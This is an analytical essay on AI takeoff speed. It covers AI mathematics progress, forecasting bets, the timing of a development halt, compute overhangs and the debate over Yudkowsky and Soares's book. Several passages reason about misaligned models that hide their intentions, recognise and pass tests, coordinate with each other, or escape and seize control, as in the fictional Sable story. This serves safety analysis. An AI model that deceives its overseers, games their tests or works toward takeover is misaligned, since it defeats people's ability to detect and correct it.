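### Mathematics, from Olympiad problems to open problems

The fastest visible change has been in mathematics. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved four of the six problems from 2024. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, according to a researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance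 on the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

The gold medal was a smaller advance than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. Another Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The models had mainly become more reliable, since each submitted a single answer to every problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved. The contest happened to have no problems rated between 25 and 50, which might have revealed more.

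Progress from there to research mathematics took little more than a year. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's lesser-known problems more or less on its own. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

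That month, OpenAI also released AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, 2026) explains that Claude found a counterexample and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

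METR's trend gives a rough way to check whether this was a jump, since high-school contests and the Riemann hypothesis seem so far apart. An Olympiad problem takes a strong contestant about an hour and a half. If a famous open problem would take ten years of expert work, or 20,000 hours, getting from one to the other requires nearly 14 doublings, which would take 49 months at the latest rate. AI took 16 months, so it arrived almost three years early. If the open problem would instead take a thousand years of work, AI arrived almost five years early, which is still less than ten years.

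That comparison probably makes the gain look too large. METR's time horizon requires success on half of all tasks of a given length, while developers can try AI on many open problems and publish the ones it solves. P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, which are about as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, were still open in late November. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and AI may be improving faster in mathematics.

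AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is also very hard to reach when the trend is this fast. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a result ten years early would be about ten billion times longer than the trend predicted, so a large practical surprise can fall short of the threshold. By this measure, the rise in AI's mathematical ability looks like an extremely fast climb rather than a discontinuity, but that distinction would have been of little use to people who had planned around the 2025 results.

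There may have been a jump in mathematics. The highest known "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich the curve's rational solutions are, rose from 28 in 2006 to 29 in 2024. AI-assisted searches then raised it to 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). At the earlier rate of one step in 18 years, three more steps would have taken 54 years, so the new record came about 52 years early and counts as a moderate discontinuity. If the trend starts in 1994, when the record was 21, the new record is only about nine years early and doesn't count. Steady progress in AI can evidently produce jumps in the fields where people use it, but their measured size depends on the period used for the trend.

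### The Olympiad forecasts

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano made forecasts about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. The main question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

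Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined the hardest problem as number 6, or as number 3 if number 6 was about geometry or if number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this question.

The terms of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* allowed proofs in ordinary language and required enough complete solutions for a gold medal, with no partial credit. The July 2025 results met these terms, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. He was right about the hardest problem, which in 2025 was number 6, and both models missed it. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved number 6, but that problem was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, and AlphaProof had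 not solved it.

Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a person who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement by two to one, which is one bit of evidence. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he too thought gold unlikely, and one commenter believed that most deep-learning researchers would have given it more than 16%.

Christiano had said beforehand that a loss might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on smoothly scaling up machine learning. Gold without the hardest problem would change his estimate somewhat less. He also cautioned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people work, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost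 no earlier trend to extend. These limits seem right. The forecasts tested how well each man could predict one ability, and the medal came after a near miss the year before.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

In an older prediction that concerns takeoff more directly, Yudkowsky said that an improving AI should spend hardly any time between the level of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein. He has argued that the range of human intelligence is tiny compared with the range of possible minds, so the village idiot is almost level with Einstein and both are far above a chimpanzee.

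In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier wrote in September 2025 that this prediction had failed because AI had already spent plenty of time in the intermediate zone. Progress in mathematics gives a rough idea of how long. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues needed a specially trained version of GPT-3 to solve about 55% of a set of grade-school word problems (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). Five years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

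Five years is much longer than the hours or days of a very fast takeoff, and people could use, test and sell intermediate systems throughout, as Christiano expected. But five years is only about 7% of the history of AI research since 1955, so Yudkowsky's picture of a narrow human range holds up better than the forecast people drew from it.

AI has also moved through the human range at different speeds for different abilities. Early in 2026, models that could solve some research problems in mathematics still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can all solve. Such a system can't be placed on a single line from idiot to Einstein. This unevenness makes it less likely that every ability will pass the human level at once, though the dangerous ones could still be among the first.

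### Above the human range

Most of these measures stop working near or soon after the point where takeoff begins. METR needs people who can complete a task, or at least judge how long it would take, so it can't get human completion times for tasks that no person can do. The Remote Labor Index gives the same credit for work slightly better than a professional's as for work far beyond it. Mathematics is an exception because a computer can check a proof that no human could have found, but a list of solved problems still doesn't show how much more capable one superhuman system is than another.

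Some threshold effects could occur only in that range. An AI that could hide all its actions from its operators, as in Yudkowsky's example, might have almost the same time horizon as one that could hide most of them, so the two would look similar in measurements made below the threshold. The smooth record since 2020 is evidence about how AI improves at work people already understand. It takes a further assumption to extend that record to abilities nobody has yet observed.

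These scores measure how well a model does when it tries to succeed at a task, so they also don't show whether safety methods that work on weaker AI will keep working on stronger AI. A model that behaves well only because it expects people to catch it misbehaving could get the same scores as one that would behave well anyway.

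## How the shape of takeoff bears on the date of a halt

Waiting for a danger sign before halting AI development works only if three things happen. A clear sign has to appear before the point of no return, the people who could order a halt have to recognise it, and enough time has to remain for the halt to take effect. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole sequence has only about a 50% chance.

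A sudden jump in capability could take AI past the point of no return before any warning sign appeared, or leave too little time to act on one that did. Rapid progress without a jump could leave just as little time, because governments do not negotiate faster when AI improves faster. Even an AI that had improved gradually could give no warning if it hid its intentions until it was sure of winning.

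MIRI predicts in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that superintelligence will kill everyone whether takeoff is fast or slow, so its case doesn't depend on a sudden jump. The prediction requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. MIRI does think very fast self-improvement is "decently likely", and treats the possibility as a reason to act soon. It compares waiting for AI to beat every human at every mental task to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. Hominids took millions of years to get halfway and two days to travel the rest.

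The comparison shows why the time AI progress has taken so far is a poor guide to the time that remains. It doesn't provide an estimate of the remaining time, which depends on how fast AI improves and how early a warning sign people choose.

### An illustrative alarm

Suppose governments decide to halt AI development when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and AI becomes able to take over when it can complete tasks that take 2,000 hours. The second figure is 50 times the first, so the length of tasks AI can complete has to double about 5.6 times to get from one to the other. Suppose also that governments need two years to agree on a halt and make it effective. These numbers are illustrative, though two years is in line with MIRI's guess that countries would take one or two years to adopt its treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that new institutions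 and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence might not speed this up dramatically.

| Doubling time | Alarm to danger, no jump | Alarm to danger, with a jump that skips three doublings | Alarm level that would leave two years, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 40 months | 19 months | 186 hours |
| 4 months | 23 months | 11 months | 31 hours |
| 2 months | 11 months | 5 months | 30 minutes |

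Without a jump, the halt comes 16 months early at the slowest speed, about a month late at the middle speed and more than a year late at the fastest. With the jump, it comes too late at every speed. Even at the slowest speed, the jump equals only 21 months of ordinary progress, which is too little to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI will have no discontinuity by that standard and still be wrong that people will have enough warning.

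Smooth acceleration can shrink the margin nearly as much as the jump does. If the first doubling after the alarm takes seven months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, AI reaches the danger level after 25 months instead of 40. That removes almost the whole margin, even though no model is far ahead of the previous one.

The last column shows how early an alarm might have to go off to give governments enough time. If the length of the tasks AI could do doubled every two months, governments would have to start acting when it could do half-hour tasks, a level the best models had passed by early 2025. In this sense, an early halt is a conditional halt whose condition AI has already met. Even the 40-hour alarm would have been going off in November 2026, and at the pace METR measured then, a response that took two years would have come nearly four months too late.

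Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right danger level, or whether task length is the right measure. If the true level were 500 hours, the interval would shrink by two doublings, or eight months at the middle speed. Recognising the alarm could be just as hard. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned about 3.6 doublings, which is wide enough that governments could argue for more than a year about whether AI had crossed a 40-hour line.

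Shortening the response time helps more reliably than guessing at a better alarm level. If governments could halt AI within six months of the alarm, they would be in time in every case in the table except the fastest one with a jump.

### What people gain by waiting

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes", by which he means giving people the option to restrain AI development if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it. This is much like the off switch Barnett and Scher propose. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, thinks the case for building the brakes is strong, and that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would already be using them a good deal as AI approached transformative power.

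One reason to build the capacity to halt AI development before trying to use it is that people may become much more willing to halt. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform people's lives and direct evidence of the dangers accumulates. A treaty that looks hopeless now might look modest in a few years. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares to show what countries can do when they are frightened enough. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars.

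Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, favoured conditional pauses in 2023 for a related reason: he thought more people would support them than an immediate pause. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that developers will probably handle it, can still agree that certain test results would justify stopping. Karnofsky expected such an agreement to attract a much broader coalition, which could tighten the conditions later. He himself put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something close to that, at between 10% and 90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon. He wrote that the world would have paused immediately if everyone had shared his views, but most people didn't. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

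Karnofsky's political argument doesn't depend on a slow takeoff, but it requires the coalition to choose conditions that AI will meet early enough. People who doubt the danger will tend to prefer conditions that AI would meet later, so a broader coalition may have less warning time.

A halt that comes too early could also make later ones harder. If nothing bad happens, people may conclude that it was pointless, and Karnofsky worried that they would think its advocates had cried wolf. A later paper raised the same problem, and a commenter replied that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely in 2026. That seems plausible, given how much more AI can do, but it depends on how large the public thinks the danger is as well as on how large it actually is.

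Delay has downsides, which limit how long a halt is worth keeping. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that civilisation faces roughly a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worth it when it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks people could easily achieve that reduction for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. On this reasoning, it would be a mistake to keep a halt in place until someone had a formal proof of safety, because the later years would reduce the risk too little.

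### Bostrom's argument for a late, short pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed argument that a halt should come late. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and in this paper he counts only the interests of people already alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Building it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below 97%.

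People could do better still by waiting while safety research reduces that chance. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if people launch superintelligence today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Suppose p is 50%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it removes 50% a year, the best delay falls to about four years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it removes only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

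Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) exists, researchers can study only its weaker precursors. Once it exists, they can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and slower gains afterwards. A month's pause just after AGI arrives would therefore improve safety more than a month's pause now. In many versions of his model the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is also best to speed up the arrival of AGI.

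Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. Carlsmith objects that leaving future generations out of a decision about human extinction would be a glaring moral omission. He also suspects that a yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high. Using his own figure of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the nine-year delay to 20 years. This probably overcorrects, since the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, but it shows how sensitive the answer is to an assumption unrelated to AI.

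Bostrom's advice depends even more on the shape of takeoff, because slowing down at the end requires a period in which AI is capable enough to make safety research much easier but not yet able to escape or take over. A gradual takeoff would probably provide one. If a single training run took AI from too weak to be informative to too strong to contain, that period would never come, and people who had hurried to reach it would have given up years of safety work for nothing. A continuous takeoff that lasted only weeks would be nearly as bad.

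Tests might help people notice when to slow down. In another of Bostrom's models, developers don't know how dangerous their AGI is, so they test it each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This strategy does better than launching on any fixed date, which is a good argument for letting a halt depend on evidence. But the model assumes that a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails half its tests. A deceptive system that recognised the tests could pass them all, so the ability that made it dangerous would also lead its developers to launch it early.

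Someone also has to be able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up, but he says leads are now only a few months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes a longer lead, of 12 months, and requires the leader to keep the risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling. A useful pause has to begin before the risk exceeds the ceiling, last long enough to make later development safe, and end before the lead runs out. In one of the paper's scenarios, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. A late pause of the length that often comes out best in Bostrom's models would therefore probably need an agreement between competitors, who would need time to negotiate it before AGI arrived.

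### Whether a pause would itself cause a jump

Some people oppose an early halt because they fear it would lead to a sudden takeoff. They argue that chips, money and ideas would build up while frontier training was illegal, and that developers would use them all at once when training became legal again, so AI would advance in one large step instead of many small ones. Researchers call these unused resources an overhang. The idea is old, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among reasons people might have for not slowing AI down, that faster work now could make progress smoother, and that smoothness might matter more than extra time.

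Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, developed the objection in 2023. She considered fast takeoff the source of almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment, because it would leave researchers little time to notice and correct a fault. Most proposals for a pause restricted training but left chip development alone. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a developer with the same budget could buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. Belrose accepted that governments could lift a pause gradually but doubted that they would, because progress in countries outside the pause would put them under pressure to end it quickly.

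A 16-fold gain from better chips would be worth roughly 14 months of ordinary progress, because effective compute for training had recently been growing about tenfold a year. Algorithms could matter far more. If they kept getting three times as efficient each year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, which together with the better chips would be worth about six years of progress. Companies could also add more chips, and if they kept doubling their stock of computing power every six months, they would have 16 times as much after two years. The size of the overhang therefore depends mainly on whether a pause covers research and the building of data centres, and less on whether individual chips keep improving.

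David Manheim, who also wrote about a moratorium in 2023, accepted that stopping temporarily and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but replied that nobody was proposing this. In his version, governments would first build the capacity to monitor AI and then agree on an international system for deciding which models developers may build. The ban on each dangerous type of model would last until experts agreed that it was safe, so the limits would not all disappear at once.

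Belrose answered that too few countries would join. She also opposed an effective global pause, because she thought the power needed to enforce it would carry a 30% to 40% risk of tyranny. She put the risk of catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at only 1% to 2%. Given those figures, she would have opposed a long global pause even if it caused no overhang.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would do more than Manheim's proposal to prevent a build-up, because it limits research and chips as well as training. It would also track new chips as factories make them. If those rules held, few new algorithms would have accumulated by the end of the halt, and inspectors would know where the chips were. But the treaty is supposed to last for decades, so if countries enforced the limits on training but not those on research, it could produce the largest overhang of all.

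Both sides rely on assumptions about politics. The overhang objection holds only if chips or algorithms keep improving during the pause, governments then lift it abruptly, and progress would have been smoother without it. Supporters of a halt have to assume that governments can restrict research as well as training, and that they will keep the restrictions through changes of leadership and relax them slowly. A badly designed pause is easier to imagine than a well-designed one. Karnofsky feared a pause that limited large training runs but not algorithms, chips or improvements to existing models, and thought that progress after it ended might be much faster than if nobody had paused. He still thought a US moratorium on training runs larger than any so far would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could bound the risk. He expected it to show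 other countries how seriously the United States took the danger.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, leans mildly towards faster progress now, for reasons close to the overhang objection. If AI starts to automate AI research sooner, fewer chips will exist at that point, so the resulting feedback loop should run more slowly and not go as far. Society would then wake up to the danger earlier and have more time to work on aligning the stronger systems that follow. MacAskill says he is fairly agnostic about this and often changes his mind. He also wants people to slow the feedback loop once it begins, and thinks how they govern it matters much more than when it starts.

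Under both MacAskill's view and Bostrom's, people would reach the alarm sooner but have more time after it. In the illustrative example, slowing the later doublings from four months to five would lengthen the warning interval by nearly six months. This helps if people would waste the earlier months and use the later ones well. But if they need the earlier months to develop a way to halt, reaching the alarm sooner without one would leave them worse off.

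### Why a halt gets harder to verify

Even if AI improved slowly and without jumps, there would be another reason to halt soon. A halt works only if countries can tell whether others are obeying it. Carlsmith gives the example of a race between two countries. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a strong reason to race too. If it isn't, racing would add 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, so you would probably rather go slowly too. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it believes the other is doing. Inspectors can provide that information, but only while there is still something to inspect.

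For now, a small number of companies, such as ASML and TSMC, are essential to making the most advanced AI chips, and frontier training needs large data centres that use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty they propose would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. They warn that delay makes this less certain because it lets chips spread and gives the supply chain time to become less concentrated.

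Better algorithms make the problem worse by letting a smaller cluster do the same work. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic research by depriving it of compute for experiments, though AI researchers could speed it up.

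The same trend helps anyone who wants to cheat with a small cluster. A 16-chip cluster, which MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, needs about two years to reach the draft's training limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after a one-year delay the same cluster could train an equally capable model in eight months, and after a two-year delay in under three months. Governments could lower the limits, but they would then have to inspect many more owners of much smaller clusters. Bostrom mentions the extreme case, in which people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware and nobody can govern those models.

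Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how a similar process could undermine an agreement after it begins. In Gan's example, two countries stop advancing their AI but continue to acquire chips, doubling their compute every six months. One starts six months behind. If it cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the other's frozen frontier, so the other would have time to find out and respond. After two years, the extra chips would cut this to less than six months. Inspectors would have to find cheating faster, and the necessary monitoring would eventually cost more than the countries gain from cooperating, after 18.9 months in this example.

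The inputs are illustrative, so comparisons between cases are more useful than the date itself. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the country behind had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while one country is well ahead in compute, though the leader may then be less willing to sign. The pause that the AI Futures Project proposes in its "Plan A" would last five years, much longer than any of these agreements, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips, or some other way to make an agreement last longer.

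Time can also make verification easier. Carlsmith expects new technology, some of it built with AI's help, to improve monitoring. Chips might report their location, for example, or prove what kind of training they had done. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to replace some physical inspections. If such tools improved faster than algorithms did, a later halt could be easier to verify than an early one. But an algorithm cannot be made secret again once it has spread, and registering a chip as it leaves the factory is much easier than finding it years later. So even a government that expects a slow takeoff and would not halt for years has good reason to start tracking chips now.

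## Whether the danger depends on the shape of takeoff

A gradual takeoff might give governments time to act. It might also let developers learn to align weak AI systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not be enough. They say that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt.

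Several reviewers who also worry about AI objected that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, which they don't expect. People at MIRI reply that it doesn't. If MIRI is right, showing that takeoff will be gradual would not be enough to justify letting it start.

### The critics' argument

According to the book, people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, and they will fail because they can't learn from their mistakes. Collier thinks this assumes that existing AI is too different from superintelligence to teach people anything about it. She expects people to have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it's fairly fast. Without "some radical discontinuity", she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it has to fail.

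Collier objects to the book's certainty and doesn't claim that superintelligence would be safe. In a later exchange with MIRI's Max Harms, Collier said that people might be fine because progress will be gradual, but would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

In a review quoted at length in the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, MacAskill complains that the book skips the period between current models and strong superintelligence. He expects developers to have vast amounts of AI labour during that period, which they could use for alignment research. People would first align an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to align a human-level one, and then work with both to align the next. They would therefore have more help with aligning a superintelligence than is available today.

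Small risks at each step of MacAskill's chain add up. If there were ten generations of AI, and each had a 95% chance of being aligned when the one before it was, the last would be aligned about 60% of the time. At 99% per generation, it would be about 90%. A smoother takeoff has smaller steps but more of them. If the steps are half the size, there are twice as many, so the whole chain is safer only if the risk per step falls by more than half. Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that, but it could well happen if each generation is good at alignment research.

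Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, says the book tacitly assumes that a sharp threshold separates superintelligence from everything before it. He cites its statement that the central difficulty is crossing "the gap between before and after". Barak expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. He thinks that if alignment were failing, the failures would grow with the models, and people would see many harmful failures before any that could kill everyone. He accepts that people might still respond badly to them.

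### Whether the book's own story contains a jump

The book includes a fictional takeover by an AI called Sable. Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept rapid self-improvement out of this story to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion. Sable can't improve itself much, and it becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control.

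Collier then conceded having overstated the role of self-improvement, but still saw a jump in the story. Sable's developers have a new technique for running it on many chips in parallel, and they leave it to think for 16 hours overnight, during which it works out how to escape and take over the world. A defender of the book answered that Sable's abilities are stronger versions of ones that earlier models had, and that real models have gained as much from one generation to the next. In his review, Scott Alexander agrees with Collier about the book's view. He thinks the authors imagine an AI going from harmless to frightening too fast for anyone to notice, though he doesn't understand why they do.

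Harms is right that the story doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't answer Collier's point about Sable's sudden overnight gain. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds that gain somewhat implausible. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he says that developers would probably try the new technique on gradually larger numbers of chips.

A commenter replied that gradual testing might still miss the danger. Suppose the company goes from 20,000 chips to 200,000, and Sable starts to misbehave at 40,000 but can hide its misbehaviour by 200,000. The company would skip the range in which it could have caught the problem, so it would face a sudden change even if Sable's ability rose smoothly with scale. Doubling the number of chips each time would be safer, but nobody knows whether it would be safe enough.

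### One critical try

Harms's more important reply is that MIRI considers current safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid noticed so late that people have only one chance to deflect it, though they already have spacecraft and plenty of useful experience. Similarly, people may learn something from an AI that attempts a takeover and fails, but they don't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

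In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that alignment wouldn't be impossible for ordinary human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks people are not on course to solve it "on the first critical try", the first time they run an AI able to take over, when a failure can't be undone.

He has since illustrated this with the example of someone raising a dragon in a city. A young dragon is safe to study, but an adult could burn the city down. Whether the dragon matures in a day or in ten years, the owner eventually has to rely on methods that have worked only on young dragons. Raising a hundred dragons that mature at different times doesn't help either. Yudkowsky thinks the change that matters is from AI that can't take over to AI that can, and that people have to go through that change however smooth progress is.

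Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then, and says Yudkowsky often conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. For instance, researchers can already build toy models of alignment failures, and can try to understand the inner workings of current models to a standard researchers haven't yet reached. They can also study in advance whether an AI would change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is.

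Christiano thinks the main problem is that nothing forces developers to do this work. In most fields, companies can't sell a product that doesn't work, but AI companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes alignment vastly harder for institutions to handle, but not so much harder as a scientific problem.

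The first of Christiano's two claims is true almost by definition, once some AI is able to take over. The second is empirical, and the shape of takeoff directly affects whether it is true, because earlier experiments are more informative if the AI they used resembles the AI that could take over. Harms holds a position between the two claims, that people will learn from weaker AI but not enough. Christiano's distinction doesn't refute that position, but it does mean that MIRI needs a further argument to get from "only one try" to "almost certain failure".

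MacAskill pressed this point in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the claim is only that current work is insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be confident that all work will fall short, including later work done with the help of human-level AI? Another commenter asked how anyone could be confident that it would be enough. MIRI has to answer MacAskill to defend the book's title, but a halt may be justified as long as nobody can answer the other commenter. Harms agrees that the book doesn't prove doom is certain, but hopes it persuades readers that superintelligence is extremely dangerous.

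### A model that behaves well because it can't win

A gradual takeoff could still hide the danger if weaker models behaved well only because they had too little chance of taking over. Suppose the first model has a 5% chance of taking over if it tries, and each new model's chance is five percentage points higher. Suppose also that every model is misaligned, values continuing to work for people 60% as much as taking over, and gets nothing if it tries and fails.

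A model in this position gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 60%. The first twelve models, whose chances run from 5% to 60%, would therefore behave well. The thirteenth would try, with a 65% chance of success. Twelve well-aligned models would have behaved just as well in ordinary use, so developers could not tell from the record of good behaviour which kind they had.

Developers could learn more by giving a weak model a fake opportunity to take over. A misaligned model that believed it had a 70% chance of success would act, and developers would catch it safely. But it might recognise the test. The table shows what developers should conclude after a model passes 20 such tests, if they initially thought it had a 50% chance of being misaligned. It assumes that an aligned model always passes, and that a misaligned one has the same independent chance of being fooled each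 time.

| Chance that each test fools a misaligned model | Chance that it passes all 20 | Remaining probability that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 82% | 45% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

Tests are very informative if they fool the model fairly often, even if most of them fail to, but they are nearly useless if they almost never fool it. Developers may not know how often their tests fool the model. The tests also may not be independent. If all 20 contain the same clue that they are fake, a model that notices the clue will pass every one, so the other 19 passes add no evidence beyond the first.

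After catching a model, developers would presumably train it not to repeat what it did. The training might remove the model's goal of taking over, or it might teach the model to recognise tests better. The model would pass the next test either way, so developers would need another way to tell which had happened, such as examining the network's internal workings or using a new kind of test kept out of training.

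The example also assumes that misaligned models are patient. A model that expected developers to replace it soon with a successor that had different goals might value waiting only 10% as much as winning. It would then attempt a takeover once its chance of success reached 15%, and people would stop it 85% of the time. Barak finds it highly unlikely that every model would hide its intentions perfectly and leave the takeover to a later one. With many copies running at several companies, he expects some to reveal their intentions. Other researchers replied that models might cooperate if they shared the same goals, and that models more aware of being tested could stop misbehaving visibly without becoming any safer.

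The shape of takeoff therefore matters even in this example. Gradual progress gives developers several models that are strong enough that a convincing test could tempt them, but probably too weak to win. A jump from a 10% chance of success to a 65% chance would skip all of these models. But gradual progress helps only if developers run good tests or some of the models are impatient.

### Shlegeris's objection

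Shlegeris accepts that developers can't safely test AI in the exact conditions that matter most, but he objects that this alone doesn't make failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To show that alignment methods would fail, Yudkowsky would have to say which differences between weaker and stronger AI would break them, and why.

Shlegeris separates two levels of capability that the dragon story combines. At one level, AI starts to plot against people. At the other, it is capable enough to defeat them. He sees no strong reason why AI should reach both at about the same time:

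- If AI starts plotting long before it could win, developers can study real plots by AI that is bad at hiding them, and see which remedies work.
- If AI becomes far more capable than people long before it starts plotting, people can use it to help align its successors.

The dangerous case is when the two levels are close together. A fast takeoff makes them more likely to be close in calendar time, so Shlegeris's objection is weaker the faster AI improves. A participant in the debate also pointed out that if the plotting AI is much weaker than the AI that could win, as in the first case, the two may be so different that remedies for one don't work on the other.

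Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between AI that can't take over and AI that can. Developers see early signs of 12 and think of another six to test for, but nobody foresees the remaining six. If a third of the developers' solutions fail because of those six, he said, everyone dies. Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change at once, since machine learning doesn't normally produce so many large discontinuities.

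Another commenter questioned whether losing a third of the solutions would be fatal. Suppose developers have three safeguards, and each has a one-in-three chance of failing. If people need all three to work, they survive about 30% of the time. If any one is enough, they survive about 96% of the time. The second figure assumes the safeguards fail independently, but a capable AI trying to escape would look for a way around all of them at once, so the real figure would probably be lower, though perhaps still well above 30%.

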